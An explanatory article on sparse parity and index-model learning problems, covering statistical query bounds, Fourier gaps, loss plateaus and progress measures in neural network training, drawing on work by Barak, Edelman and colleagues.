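# Sparse parity and multi-index targets as tests of hidden progress in neural network training

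## What are sparse parities and index models, and why train networks on them?

Sparse parities, single-index models and multi-index models are artificial learning problems in which the correct answer depends on a small, hidden part of a large input. Machine-learning theorists train neural networks on them because the error tends to stay almost constant for most of the run and then drop quickly to almost nothing, even though the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) move towards the solution throughout. Barak, Edelman and colleagues described this behaviour for parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They had in mind the abrupt appearance of new abilities in large language models, and chose a simple problem in which something similar happens.

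### The parity task

Take n input bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. A fixed but unknown set S of k bits, the support, determines the label y, which is the product of the bits in it:

y = χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ

This is the (n, k)-parity task, and "sparse" means that k is much smaller than n. With n = 5 and S = {1, 3, 4}, the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) has the label (+1)(−1)(+1) = −1. Flipping bit 3 reverses the label, while flipping bit 2 or bit 5 leaves it unchanged. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb controlled by k out of n switches, where flipping any one of those k switches toggles the bulb regardless of the others' positions. The learner receives random examples and must find S to predict the labels of new inputs.

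What makes this hard is that different parities are uncorrelated. Let G be a guessed support other than S. Any bit in both sets appears twice in the product of the two parities, and xᵢ² = 1, so only the bits in exactly one of the sets remain:

E[χ_S(x) χ_G(x)] = E[∏ xᵢ over the bits in exactly one of S and G]

= ∏ E[xᵢ] = 0, because the bits are independent and each has mean zero.

If a guess has k−1 correct bits and one wrong bit, its product with the label reduces to a product of two bits, which averages zero. The guess therefore agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess with every bit wrong. Leaving out the doubtful bit does not help, because one bit then remains in the product and its average is also zero.

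Take n = 50 and k = 3. There are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 candidate supports. Each noiseless example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, and log₂ 19,600 is about 14.3, so about 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right triple. (A wrong candidate can fit all 15 examples by luck; after 25, the chance that any does is below one in a thousand.) But the obvious way to use those examples is to check the triples one by one, and ruling out a triple doesn't show which of its bits were right. With k = 10 the gap is much larger, since about 34 examples are enough in principle to identify the support, but there are about ten billion candidates.

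### From bits to directions

Single-index models replace the hidden bits with a hidden direction. The input x is now a vector of d real numbers, usually independent standard Gaussians, and

y = g(u·x)

for an unknown unit vector u and a function g of one variable, the link function. For instance, let g(z) = z² and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, …, 0). An input that begins (1, 2, …) has the projection u·x = 2.2 and so the label 4.84, whatever its other coordinates are.

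With this target too, simple statistics can fail to reveal the direction u. The simplest way to estimate u is to average y·x over many examples. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, show that this average tends to E[g′(z)]·u, where z is a standard Gaussian. For g(z) = z², the factor is E[2z] = 0, so the average does not reveal u, but a second-order average, of y(xxᵀ − I), does. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, both averages tend to zero, so third-order statistics are needed. The lowest order at which any signal appears is called the information exponent, and it largely determines how long plain gradient descent takes. Bruna and Hsu also show that, with the link function known and unlimited data, the squared error of a candidate direction depends only on the cosine of the angle between it and u, called the overlap.

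A multi-index model allows several hidden directions:

y = g(Wx)

The matrix W has only a few rows, far fewer than d, and they span the index space. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) uses this definition, lets g include noise, and treats single-index models as the case with one row. One example in *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) is the Gaussian parity, sign(z₁·z₂·…·z_r), where each zⱼ is the projection of the input onto one hidden direction. With two directions, the label is +1 when the projections have the same sign and −1 otherwise.

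A sparse parity has the same form, except that the inputs are bits. If W picks out the k relevant bits and g multiplies them, then y = g(Wx) is χ_S(x). But it is safer to call the parity a Boolean relative than a special case, because the number of directions is ambiguous on bits. For example, the sum of three relevant bits can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the parity is then +1, −1, +1 or −1, so a zigzag function of one projection reproduces the three-bit parity exactly. Barak and colleagues used this fact to build single neurons that can represent a parity. Gaussian inputs remove the ambiguity, which is one reason theorists like them. They also have no preferred axes, so the learner searches a continuum of directions rather than a finite list of subsets, as it does for parities.

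### Little data, much computation

About k log n examples are enough to identify a parity, but there are about nᵏ candidates to search. Whether a learner must do that search depends on how it is allowed to use the data. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner asks queries instead of seeing individual examples. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) defines a query as a question about the probability that a random labelled example has some property, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is positive". The learner receives this probability to within a tolerance τ, which can be achieved by averaging over about 1/τ² examples.

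The bound for parities holds because they are orthogonal. A bounded query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies the label by some function b(x). Only the second part depends on S, through the correlation between b and χ_S. Since the parities are orthogonal and b is bounded by 1, the squared correlations of b with all the parities sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ. For every other support, the oracle may return the same uninformative answer. One query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries succeed only if T/τ² is at least of order nᵏ. With 19,600 triples and a tolerance of 0.1, that means at least about 196 queries.

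Gaussian elimination avoids this problem. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknowns, where unknown i is 1 if bit i belongs to the support. About n examples determine the solution, and elimination finds it in polynomial time. The method adds individual examples together, which no statistical query can do, but this also means it needs clean labels. Blum and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability only ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ. On 50 bits, elimination typically combines about 25 examples, and at an error rate of 5% their sum is correct 53.6% of the time. The same noise only reduces an average correlation from 1 to 0.9.

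The statistical-query bound does not cover every algorithm, even when the data are noisy. Blum and colleagues found an algorithm outside the model that sums fewer examples and tolerates noise, in time slightly below exponential in n. For sparse noisy parities, most theorists believe that any algorithm needs roughly n^(ck) steps, for some constant c. Several cryptographic schemes assume this, but nobody has proved it. Gaussian index models can show a similar gap. Damian and colleagues explain that a brute-force fit needs a number of examples proportional to d, whereas the efficient algorithms they consider need a higher power of d for some targets.

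### Gradient descent and the plateau

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and each step moves the weights θ a little in the direction that lowers the average loss on a batch of examples:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η now stands for the step size. Every entry of the gradient is an average over examples, so a training run resembles a long series of statistical queries, with a tolerance that shrinks as the batch grows.

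Edelman and colleagues restated the query bound in terms of the number of weights r, the number of steps T, the gradient error τ and the probability of success δ. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of candidate supports, then for at least one support, the first T steps are statistically independent of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with n = 50, k = 10, 10,000 weights, gradients accurate to 0.1 and δ = ½, roughly the first 2,500 steps may contain no information about the target. However, the proof lets an adversary choose the gradient errors within τ, which does not happen in real training. The bound is also nearly useless at k = 3, because with the same n, τ and δ, a single step of a 1,000-weight network already exceeds the limit. It therefore can't explain the plateaus that experimenters see on such small tasks. The accepted explanation involves the Fourier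 gap, a small difference between the average gradients on relevant and irrelevant bits.

The four resources can replace one another. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a sufficiently precise gradient of one suitably chosen neuron identifies any k-sparse parity in a single round. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns the task from about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. This is consistent with a bound of nᵏ queries, since one gradient contains at least n queries. The bound can also fail. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that when numerical precision is fine enough relative to the batch size, gradient descent on a specially built network can imitate any algorithm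 that works from samples. Ordinary networks do not seem to get around the bound in this way.

What they do show is a loss plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes. Barak and colleagues trained fully connected networks, transformers and several less usual designs on small parities, and almost all of them stayed near chance for a long time and then improved fast. (Wide networks with polynomial activations were an exception: their error fell steadily from the start.)

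Most of those runs used online training, in which every batch consists of fresh examples. Because no example repeats, the network cannot memorise the training data, and a flat training loss means a flat test loss too. But the amount of data grows with the number of steps. Ten thousand steps with batches of 32 use 320,000 examples, although 15 are enough in principle to determine the target.

The alternative is to fix a data set and pass over it many times. This needs far less data. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks reached perfect test accuracy on a parity of 3 bits out of 20 from about 300 training examples. But when data is reused, a network can also lower its training loss by fitting accidental correlations in the sample without finding the rule, as *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) points out. If the network learns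 the rule long after memorising the training data, the delay is known as grokking. In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues saw grokking when the data set was barely large enough, and found that wider networks could succeed with less data.

More distinct training examples can lower a network's final accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found this in transformers trained on non-sparse parities, where about half the bits are relevant. Training accuracy also stayed low, which suggests that the extra examples slowed optimisation rather than worsened generalisation. Results from online training and from reused data should therefore be interpreted separately.

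### Why fixed features fall short

In principle, one could train only a network's last layer and keep its internal features fixed. Kernel methods similarly compute a fixed set of features from the input and learn only how to weight them. A very wide network whose weights stay close to their initial values behaves almost like a kernel method, with its neural tangent kernel as the fixed kernel.

A small list of features fixed before the support is known cannot fit every sparse parity well. The k-parities are orthogonal and have length 1, so if the list has D features, the squared lengths of the parities' projections onto the space the features span add up to at most D. On average, the features therefore capture at most a fraction D/(number of k-parities) of a parity's squared length. With 1,960 features and 19,600 triples that is 10%, so for at least one triple the best possible fit leaves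 at least 90% of the squared error, however much data the learner has. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) uses the same dimension count to show the limits of networks with random, untrained first layers. Barak and colleagues state a version for classification losses, which depends on the size of the learned coefficients as well as D.

A large enough kernel can represent the target, since a list of all 19,600 triple products includes the correct one, but learning it takes a lot of data. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) shows that to learn a degree-D target in d dimensions with unknown support, any linear method needs on the order of dᴰ samples and dᴰ features. The result covers both Boolean and Gaussian inputs.

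Barak and colleagues often used narrow networks, in one case a single neuron with a sinusoidal activation. A kernel with so few features could not fit all the parities, so these networks must have changed their internal weights to pick out the relevant bits, which is called feature learning. For index models, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) defines feature learning as learning the space that the hidden directions span.

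### Checking progress against a known answer

The experimenter chooses the relevant features of these targets, which nobody can write down in advance for photographs or text. For a parity they are the bits in S, and for an index model they are the hidden directions. The network isn't told what they are, but the experimenter can use them at any training step to compare the weights on the relevant bits with those on the rest, or to compute the overlap between a neuron and the hidden direction. This makes it possible to test whether some internal quantity predicts the time left until success. Such a quantity is usually called a progress measure.

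Comparing a network's weights with the known hidden direction can reveal either progress or a lack of it. Montanari and Wang trained one neuron on g(z) = z² in 5,000 dimensions, reusing the same 87,500 examples throughout. At first the training loss fell, but the test loss stayed near its starting value and the neuron remained badly aligned with the hidden direction. Alignment and generalisation came later, together. The early fall in training loss was overfitting, which would have been easy to mistake for learning without knowing the hidden direction.

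Researchers can also set the difficulty through n and k, and can train the same network on random labels as a control. The inputs are idealised. Edelman and colleagues call sparse parity a toy problem, though a provably hard one, but the wide networks and sparse starting weights that helped on it also helped on some of the 16 real tabular data sets they tried. Barak and colleagues left open how many natural tasks contain a parity-like search. Researchers have no list of correct features for a language model, so a measure meant for language models has to work without one. They can first test such a measure on parities, where they can check it against the true support.

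## How does gradient descent find the hidden bits while the loss stays flat?

A wrong guess at the support matches the labels half the time, no matter how many of its bits are right, so it isn't obvious why training a network on a parity works at all. Barak and colleagues first tested how widely it works, then looked for the signal that gradient descent follows.

### The training experiments

The main tests covered 15 network configurations. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and either the ReLU activation max(0, z) or the activation zᵏ. Eight were single neurons with one of four oscillating activations (two zigzags, a polynomial and a sine wave), each tested with and without a trainable output layer. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies k linear functions of the input.

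Barak and colleagues trained each configuration on n = 10, 20 and 30 bits with k = 2, 3 and 4, using eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. That makes 13,365 combinations. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps.

The test is lenient, since a setting could pass even if 20 of its 25 runs failed. It shows that ordinary training can find the support in all these settings, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably training does so. With large enough batches, though, nearly every run converged. Three further configurations were more fragile. Networks with only k hidden neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity, needed batches of at least 16. A small transformer also needed batches of at least 16, along with Adam, an optimiser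 that adapts the step size for each weight.

Barak and colleagues flipped labels at random to test whether the networks had found Gaussian elimination, which solves the noiseless problem quickly. A ReLU network with 100 neurons learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 even with 49% of the labels wrong, though it took far longer. Gaussian elimination fails with that much noise. The noise reduces the average correlation to 0.02 of its noiseless value, but a learner can compensate with about 2,500 times as much data.

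### Is it a random search?

Barak and colleagues made four observations that count against the idea that random variation between batches moves the weights around until they land on a solution. A run of 100,000 steps is long enough for such a search to try every possible support, since there are only 27,405 of them with 30 bits and k = 4.

The starting weights are not biased towards functions of few bits, and the chance that a random network is noticeably correlated with a sparse parity is exponentially small in n. A blind search through weight space should therefore take time exponential in n, whatever k is. On small instances, however, the measured training times grew like n^(αk), with a small constant α that depended on the architecture.

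In a million runs of a memoryless random search over possible sets of hidden bits, about 10,000 (1%) would succeed within the first hundredth of the average search time. Barak and colleagues trained a million networks and saw no successes near the start, though they did see a long tail of very slow runs. This result alone is not decisive, because a random search that needed some minimum time to move the weights would have no instant successes either.

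The dependence on initialisation is harder to reconcile with random search. When several runs started from the same weights but used different random batches, their loss curves were nearly identical, whereas training time varied widely between runs with different starting weights. If the random guesses came from the batches, training time should depend on the batches rather than the starting weights.

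Finally, the scaling gets worse at larger n. On a plot of log time against log n, the points for small n lie on a straight line, which then bends upwards. Trying random subsets would keep the same exponent throughout. Because of this bend, the favourable scaling on small problems doesn't extrapolate to larger ones, at least with a constant learning rate. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift during training and degrade the initial signal, but they did not establish this.

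In a separate experiment, Barak and colleagues trained ReLU networks with between 1 and 3 million neurons on parities of 3 bits out of 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Training times levelled off as the networks got wider. If each neuron searched independently, r neurons would find the support about r times as fast, and the largest network should have finished almost at once even at 50 bits, where it has about 150 neurons for every possible triple. Extra neurons mainly shortened the slowest runs, as one would expect if a wide network is less likely to draw only unlucky starting weights.

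### The signal in the first gradient

So what are the networks following? Take a single ReLU neuron with output max(0, w·x), set all its weights to 1, and let n be odd so that the sum of the bits is never zero. Use the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output. The derivative of the ReLU is 1 when the sum of the bits is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average gradient on weight i is

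gᵢ = −E[y·xᵢ·1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0)]

The last factor equals (1 + Maj(x))/2, where Maj(x) is the majority function: +1 if most bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. The constant part contributes nothing, because y·xᵢ averages zero. This leaves

gᵢ = −½ E[y·xᵢ·Maj(x)]

The product y·xᵢ reduces to k−1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ appears twice and cancels, and has k+1 bits if bit i is irrelevant. The weights on relevant and irrelevant bits therefore receive different gradients whenever the majority function correlates differently with products of k−1 bits than with products of k+1 bits.

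Five bits and k = 2 are enough to see this. Let the support be {1, 2}.

For weight 1, y·x₁ = x₂. Bit 2 decides the majority only when the other four bits tie, which happens in 6 of their 16 settings, and then the majority equals x₂. In the other settings the majority does not depend on x₂, so x₂ times the majority averages to zero. The correlation is therefore 6/16, and g₁ = −3/16. By symmetry g₂ is the same.

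For weight 3, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. Half the time bits 4 and 5 cancel, so the first three bits determine the majority. The majority equals their product in the two settings where all three agree and has the opposite sign in the other six, so the correlation is −1/2. The other half of the time bits 4 and 5 agree, and the majority takes their value unless the first three bits all have the opposite value, which gives a correlation of +1/4. The two correlations average to −1/8, so g₃ = +1/16, and g₄ and g₅ are the same.

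So one step of gradient descent raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. The gradient already differs between the relevant bits and the others, even though the neuron cannot represent the parity.

This is consistent with the orthogonality of parities because the majority function is not a parity. Any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities (its Fourier expansion), where each weight is the function's correlation with that parity. The majority function correlates slightly with every parity of odd size, and more strongly with each small one than with each large one.

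Barak and colleagues call the difference in size a Fourier gap. In the example it is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8. They prove that if an estimate of the gradient is accurate to within half the gap in every entry, the k largest entries of the estimate are exactly those in the support.

The gap also exists for larger n, but it is smaller. For the majority function and even k, the gradient on a relevant bit is (n−k)/(k−1) times as large as on an irrelevant one. This ratio is large enough, but the absolute size of the gap falls like n^(−(k−1)/2). Since the error of an average falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, a learner needs about n^(k−1) examples to detect the gap. For 31 bits and k = 2, half the gap equals four standard errors with about 6,600 examples. For k = 4, the same precision takes about 6.5 million.

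When k is odd, this neuron receives no signal. The products then have even length, so flipping all the bits leaves each product unchanged but reverses the majority. The majority function is therefore uncorrelated with every such product. A bias term breaks this symmetry by shifting the threshold away from zero. Without one, some of the experimental setups failed for odd k.

No comparable formula is available for other starting weights, so Barak and colleagues computed gradients on small problems by summing over all possible inputs. With 15 bits and uniform or Gaussian starting weights, a sizable share of neurons had gaps about as large as the majority function's, and the same held for sine activations. These checks used a weaker definition of the gap, which guarantees only that the largest gradient entry belongs to a relevant bit. The gap also grew during training in ten runs of a sine neuron,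 so weight drift can help as well as hurt.

### From a weak signal to a trained network

A batch of 32 is far too small to show the gap in a single step. With 31 bits and k = 4, the average gradient on a relevant weight (the signal) is about 0.0025, while the sampling noise is about 0.125, fifty times larger. But the signal has the same direction at every step while the noise varies randomly, so over T steps the signal adds up in proportion to T and the noise only in proportion to √T. If the average gradient stayed as it was at the start, the two would be equal after about 2,500 steps, and the signal would be four times the noise after 40,000.

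Barak and colleagues sketch the mechanism as a set of random walks in which the relevant ones have a drift. This accounts for several of the earlier observations. There are no early successes because the drift takes time to accumulate. Starting weights matter because they set the size of the gap. Adding neurons doesn't help much because each one has to accumulate its own drift, in parallel with the others. The sketch also suggests measuring progress by how far the weights have moved.

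The loss stays flat because the output depends on all the weights together. In the runs Barak and colleagues plotted, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. Different neurons reach this point at different times, which gives some loss curves a staircase shape.

In deeper networks, the signal need not be present in any single layer. If the activation is z², a first-layer neuron trained by itself has an average gradient of exactly zero on any parity of more than two bits. This is because the activation's derivative is linear in the input, and a linear function can't detect the required product of two or more bits. Later layers multiply the gradient by other functions of the input, which makes longer products detectable. Barak and colleagues trained three-layer networks of this kind, with two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in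 the second, on parities of up to 4 bits. All ten random seeds converged within 20,000 steps.

### What the convergence theorem proves

The random-walk argument is a sketch, because it treats the gradient as fixed while the weights move. Barak and colleagues also prove that a complete training procedure succeeds, but under conditions that avoid this difficulty:

- k is even, n is odd, and n is at least of order k⁴ (up to logarithms).
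- The starting weights are all +1 or −1, and the neurons come in pairs with opposite output weights, so that the network's initial output is zero.
- The width is at least of order k·2ᵏ, again up to logarithms, and does not grow with n.
- Each batch contains of order nᵏ·log n examples.

For fixed k, training with the hinge loss and a suitable learning-rate schedule then brings the expected loss below any chosen ε in a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/ε.

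The theorem applies to a schedule that trains the first layer for only one step. In that step, the weight decay is strong enough to erase the starting weights, leaving only the rescaled gradient in the first layer. In neurons that began with the right combination of signs on the support, every relevant weight is now close to 1/(2k) and every irrelevant weight is much smaller. Among these neurons, k have different biases that allow a weighted sum of their outputs to reproduce the parity. The later steps keep the first layer frozen and fit only the output weights, which is a convex problem with no bad local minima.

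The support therefore emerges in a single step, as Barak and colleagues note in a footnote. The theorem confirms that the first gradient contains enough information to solve the task. Experiments with batches of 1 or 32 appear to show that small batches amplify that information gradually, but the theorem does not prove this. The batch has to be about n times larger than the n^(k−1) examples that reveal the support, partly because small errors on the n−k irrelevant weights add up in the neuron's output.

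### A network whose plateau can be solved exactly

To get a plateau out of the mathematics, Barak and colleagues turned to a simplified PolyNet. Divide the n inputs into k blocks of n′ = n/k inputs each, and assume that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. The network computes one linear function per block and multiplies the results:

f(x) = ⟨w₁, x_{P₁}⟩ · ⟨w₂, x_{P₂}⟩ · … · ⟨w_k, x_{P_k}⟩

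where x_{Pᵢ} stands for the inputs in block i. They call this a disjoint-PolyNet. The assumption about the blocks gives some of the answer away, but (n′)ᵏ supports are still possible, a constant fraction of the original number when k is fixed.

Write vᵢ for the weight on the relevant bit of block i. The label is the product of the relevant bits, and the blocks are independent, so the average gradient of the correlation loss factorises. On every irrelevant weight it is exactly zero. On the relevant weight of block i it is minus the product of the other relevant weights. In the limit of very small steps, with exact gradients, each relevant weight therefore obeys

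dvᵢ/dt = ∏_{j≠i} vⱼ

and the irrelevant weights never move. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to one another, and the equation becomes dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k = 3 this is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1 − t)

The weight doubles by t = ½ and goes to infinity at t = 1, by which time the error has reached zero.

How often does the network misclassify an input on the way there? In each block the relevant bit contributes ±v, and the other n′−1 bits add a random sum with a standard deviation of √(n′−1). With 100 inputs per block that is about 10, ten times the initial contribution of the relevant bit. A block has the wrong sign when the random sum outweighs the relevant bit, and the network errs when an odd number of blocks have the wrong sign. If p is the probability that the random sum is smaller in size than v, the error is ½ − ½p³. Treating the random sum as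 Gaussian gives these values:

| Share of the training time | Relevant weight v | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 49.97% |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 80% | 5 | 47% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 | 6% |

After 80% of the time has passed, the relevant weights have grown fivefold, but the error is only three percentage points better than guessing. Growth is slow at first because how fast each weight grows depends on the size of the others. Cubing p then hides most of the growth, since at the 80% mark p is already 0.38 but p³ is only 0.06.

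Barak and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, the share of the time spent above 49% error tends to 1 as the blocks grow, and that the remaining share is at most of order (n′)^(1−k/2). In the example, the error falls below 49% after 71% of the time has passed. With 10,000 inputs per block, it would do so after 97%. If the starting weights are random signs, the result holds when the product of the relevant weights is positive, which has probability 1/2. When the product is negative, the relevant weights shrink towards zero instead.

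They call this a loss plateau, but the theorem is about the classification error. The exact correlation loss of this network is −v³, which falls from −1 to −125 over the first 80% of the time. An observer would see this progress with unlimited data, but not with ordinary batches. The network's outputs are typically of size 1,000 at the start, so a loss averaged over 32 examples has a standard error of nearly 180, and at the 80% mark the noise is still about twice the signal. In this model, the training curve looks flat partly because the loss is measured imprecisely.

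For the same architecture, Barak and colleagues also prove that training with noisy gradients works at any batch size, even one example per step. The theorem for ReLU networks lacks this small-batch guarantee. They bound the noise accumulated on every weight over the whole run and show that the drift on the relevant weights eventually exceeds it. Their bound on the number of steps is about (n′)^(2k−1), up to logarithmic factors. With k = 3 and blocks of 100, that is 10 billion steps, compared with a million possible supports, so the result establishes that training converges but doesn't explain why it is fast.

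Progress can be slow even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies another product-like model, a tensor network that learns the parity of all n bits. Its n−1 small tensors are arranged in a tree and pass information from the inputs to the output. The loss has no spurious local minima, so a downhill path always exists. But from one half-learned state, every such path has order at least n/2, which means roughly that the first term to reduce the loss has at least that degree in the distance travelled. The disjoint-PolyNet has a mild version of the same problem, because if its relevant weights start near zero, the loss changes only in proportion to the product of k small numbers.

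### What later proofs added

For ordinary two-layer networks, Kou and colleagues reduced the total number of examples needed from about n^(k+1) to about n^(k−1). Their network uses the activation zᵏ and has output weights fixed at +1 or −1. With this activation, the average gradient is exactly zero on irrelevant bits, as in the disjoint-PolyNet, so no Fourier gap is needed and k can be odd.

At each step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction η. The update then adds or subtracts η according to the sign of the gradient, unless the gradient falls below a threshold and counts as zero. In about half the neurons, the output weight matches the product of the signs of the k relevant weights. In these neurons, a relevant weight that starts at 1 goes to (1 − η)·1 + η = 1, so it doesn't change. An irrelevant weight has a gradient that counts as zero, so decay multiplies it by 1 − η at every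 step. In the other half of the neurons, the relevant weights shrink even faster than the irrelevant ones. After a number of steps proportional to log n, all weights are close to zero except the relevant weights of the matching neurons.

In this procedure, the relevant weights never grow but stand out because all the others decay. Each batch has about n^(k−1) examples, enough that the thresholded sign of every gradient entry is correct from the first step with high probability, so the first gradient again reveals the support. Kou and colleagues closed the gap in the amount of data, but their proof doesn't cover training with small batches. They contrast it with *SGD learning on neural networks*, which proves a result for training on one example per step over about n^(k−1) steps, but with Gaussian inputs and the two layers trained in separate phases. They also note that the sign update relies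 on the data being in its natural coordinates, with one bit per input.

According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that a fully connected network of bounded size, whose starting weights favour no direction, needs at least on the order of n^(k−1) online gradient descent steps to learn a k-bit parity with k ≥ 2. They have proved this only under specific assumptions, for example when the algorithm follows the exact average gradient with noise added.

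A large enough network can learn without precise gradients. The single-neuron result in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* assumes a gradient error smaller than half of a gap that depends on n and k. The same paper constructs a network with on the order of n^(k−1) neurons that needs only a fixed precision, however large n is. This network contains a small subnetwork for every set of k−1 bits. The gradient of each subnetwork is approximately 1 if adding one more bit completes the support and 0 if it does not. This is an exhaustive parallel search, with the candidate sets built into the starting weights.

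### Width, data and luck

That construction seems to conflict with the width experiment, in which adding millions of neurons did not speed up learning. The results differ because of how much the neurons vary and how much data is available. Edelman and colleagues returned to the question with a fixed, reused data set.

Edelman and colleagues start each neuron with only s of its n weights switched on, chosen at random. Suppose n = 50, k = 4 and s = 10. The probability that a neuron has all four relevant bits among its ten active ones is about 1 in 1,100. They call such a neuron a lottery ticket. Training it is much easier, because gradient descent has to find the 4 bits among 10 instead of 50. Ignoring constants, the number of examples needed to detect the neuron's Fourier gap falls from n^(k−1), which is 125,000, to s^(k−1), which is 1,000. A network with several thousand neurons will probably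 contain at least one lottery ticket, and training can then build on it.

For even k, they prove that a width of order (n/s)ᵏ and about (s/k)^(k−1)·n²·log n examples are enough, so the experimenter can trade width against examples by choosing s. When s is proportional to n, a network of constant width works but needs about n^(k+1) examples, as in the 2022 theorem. When s is a constant, the number of examples drops to about n² log n, and the width rises to about nᵏ.

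A neuron with fewer active weights than relevant bits can also start with an advantage if all its active weights fall on relevant bits. With two active weights and four relevant bits among 50, the chance of this is 6 in 1,225, or about 1 in 200. Training then has to find only the other two bits. Edelman and colleagues prove that one gradient step from such a start produces a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity, but they could not extend the proof to the full training run. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* also reduces the number of bits left to find, by revealing one bit of a three-bit parity. This leaves a two-bit problem, which a network can learn from roughly as many examples as there are input bits.

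The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Edelman and colleagues varied network width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and data set size from 100 to a million examples. Wide networks generalised perfectly from data sets far smaller than nᵏ. Greater width also raised the share of successful runs and reduced the number of training steps needed. Among the sparse initialisations they tried, starting each neuron with two nonzero weights worked best. Ordinary dense initialisation showed the same trade-off between width and data, although the proofs do not cover it.

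In some narrower networks, using more data lowered the success rate and lengthened training. This effect disappeared at larger widths.

Some neurons are lucky in their starting weights. A lucky neuron saves only some time when fresh data is unlimited, because an unlucky one gets as many examples as it needs. With a small data set, an unlucky neuron may never receive a usable signal, so the run's success can depend on having a lucky one. The role of the starting weights fits the 2022 finding that runs from the same initialisation take about the same time, and it means that some information about when a network will succeed is present before training begins.

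## Which quantities show the progress that the loss conceals?

Barak and colleagues formally defined progress measures in an appendix and plotted three of them: the weights on the relevant bits, the Fourier gap along the training path, and the largest distance any weight has moved. They differ mainly in how much an observer has to know to compute them.

### What counts as a progress measure

Let T be the step at which training succeeds. The state at step t includes the current weights and any other recorded information, such as the starting weights and the step count. A progress measure is a function of this state that is statistically dependent on the remaining time, T − t, so knowing its value changes the odds of finishing soon, even if only slightly.

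Almost every algorithm except a memoryless one has a quantity that meets this requirement. If a learner repeatedly picks one of the 19,600 triples of 50 bits at random, tests it, and forgets the result, the expected wait is 19,600 guesses at the start and still 19,600 after 50,000 failures, so nothing in its state helps predict when it will finish. If the learner works through a fixed list instead, the step count meets the requirement. For a randomly chosen support, the expected wait is about 9,800 tests at the start and about 4,800 after 10,000 failures, even though those failures have not identified any relevant bits.

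The step count is a progress measure for neural networks too, because their runs never succeed very early. We can therefore infer little about how a network learns from the existence of a progress measure.

Even the test error can qualify as a progress measure. The disjoint-PolyNet is deterministic, so an observer who knew its error exactly could calculate the time left. But with three blocks of 100 inputs, the observer would need roughly 320,000 test inputs for the fall in error over the first half of training to equal two standard errors. The definition doesn't account for how early an observer can detect the change, or how much data or computation that takes.

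Edelman's talk slides, *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, add the condition that the measure must improve continuously throughout training. This excludes a quantity that stays flat and then jumps. But the step count of an exhaustive search still meets the stricter definition, so the definition doesn't guarantee that a measure has anything to do with features.

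### The weights on the relevant bits

The most direct measure is the size of the weights on the bits in the support, relative to the other weights. In the plots by Barak and colleagues, the weights on the support grow gradually through the plateau, and the loss falls once they are clearly larger than the rest.

These weights can be useful before that point. Suppose the three relevant bits have weights among the ten largest, but not yet the three largest. The network's predictions could still be close to chance, but someone who stopped training there and searched only the ten bits with the largest weights would have 120 triples to test instead of 19,600.

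Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as the height nears a metre. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states a general proposition that a smoothly rising hidden score can look like a jump when the metric has a threshold.

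The hurdle comparison makes progress on a parity look a little easier to detect than it is. Anyone watching the hurdle could measure the height of the jump instead of scoring it pass or fail. Replacing the error rate with the loss doesn't help much with a parity, because the measured loss is flat too, so the observer has to look inside the network.

For the disjoint-PolyNet, the relevant weight gives the remaining time exactly. For k = 3, rearranging v(t) = 1/(1 − t) gives

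time remaining = 1 − t = 1/v

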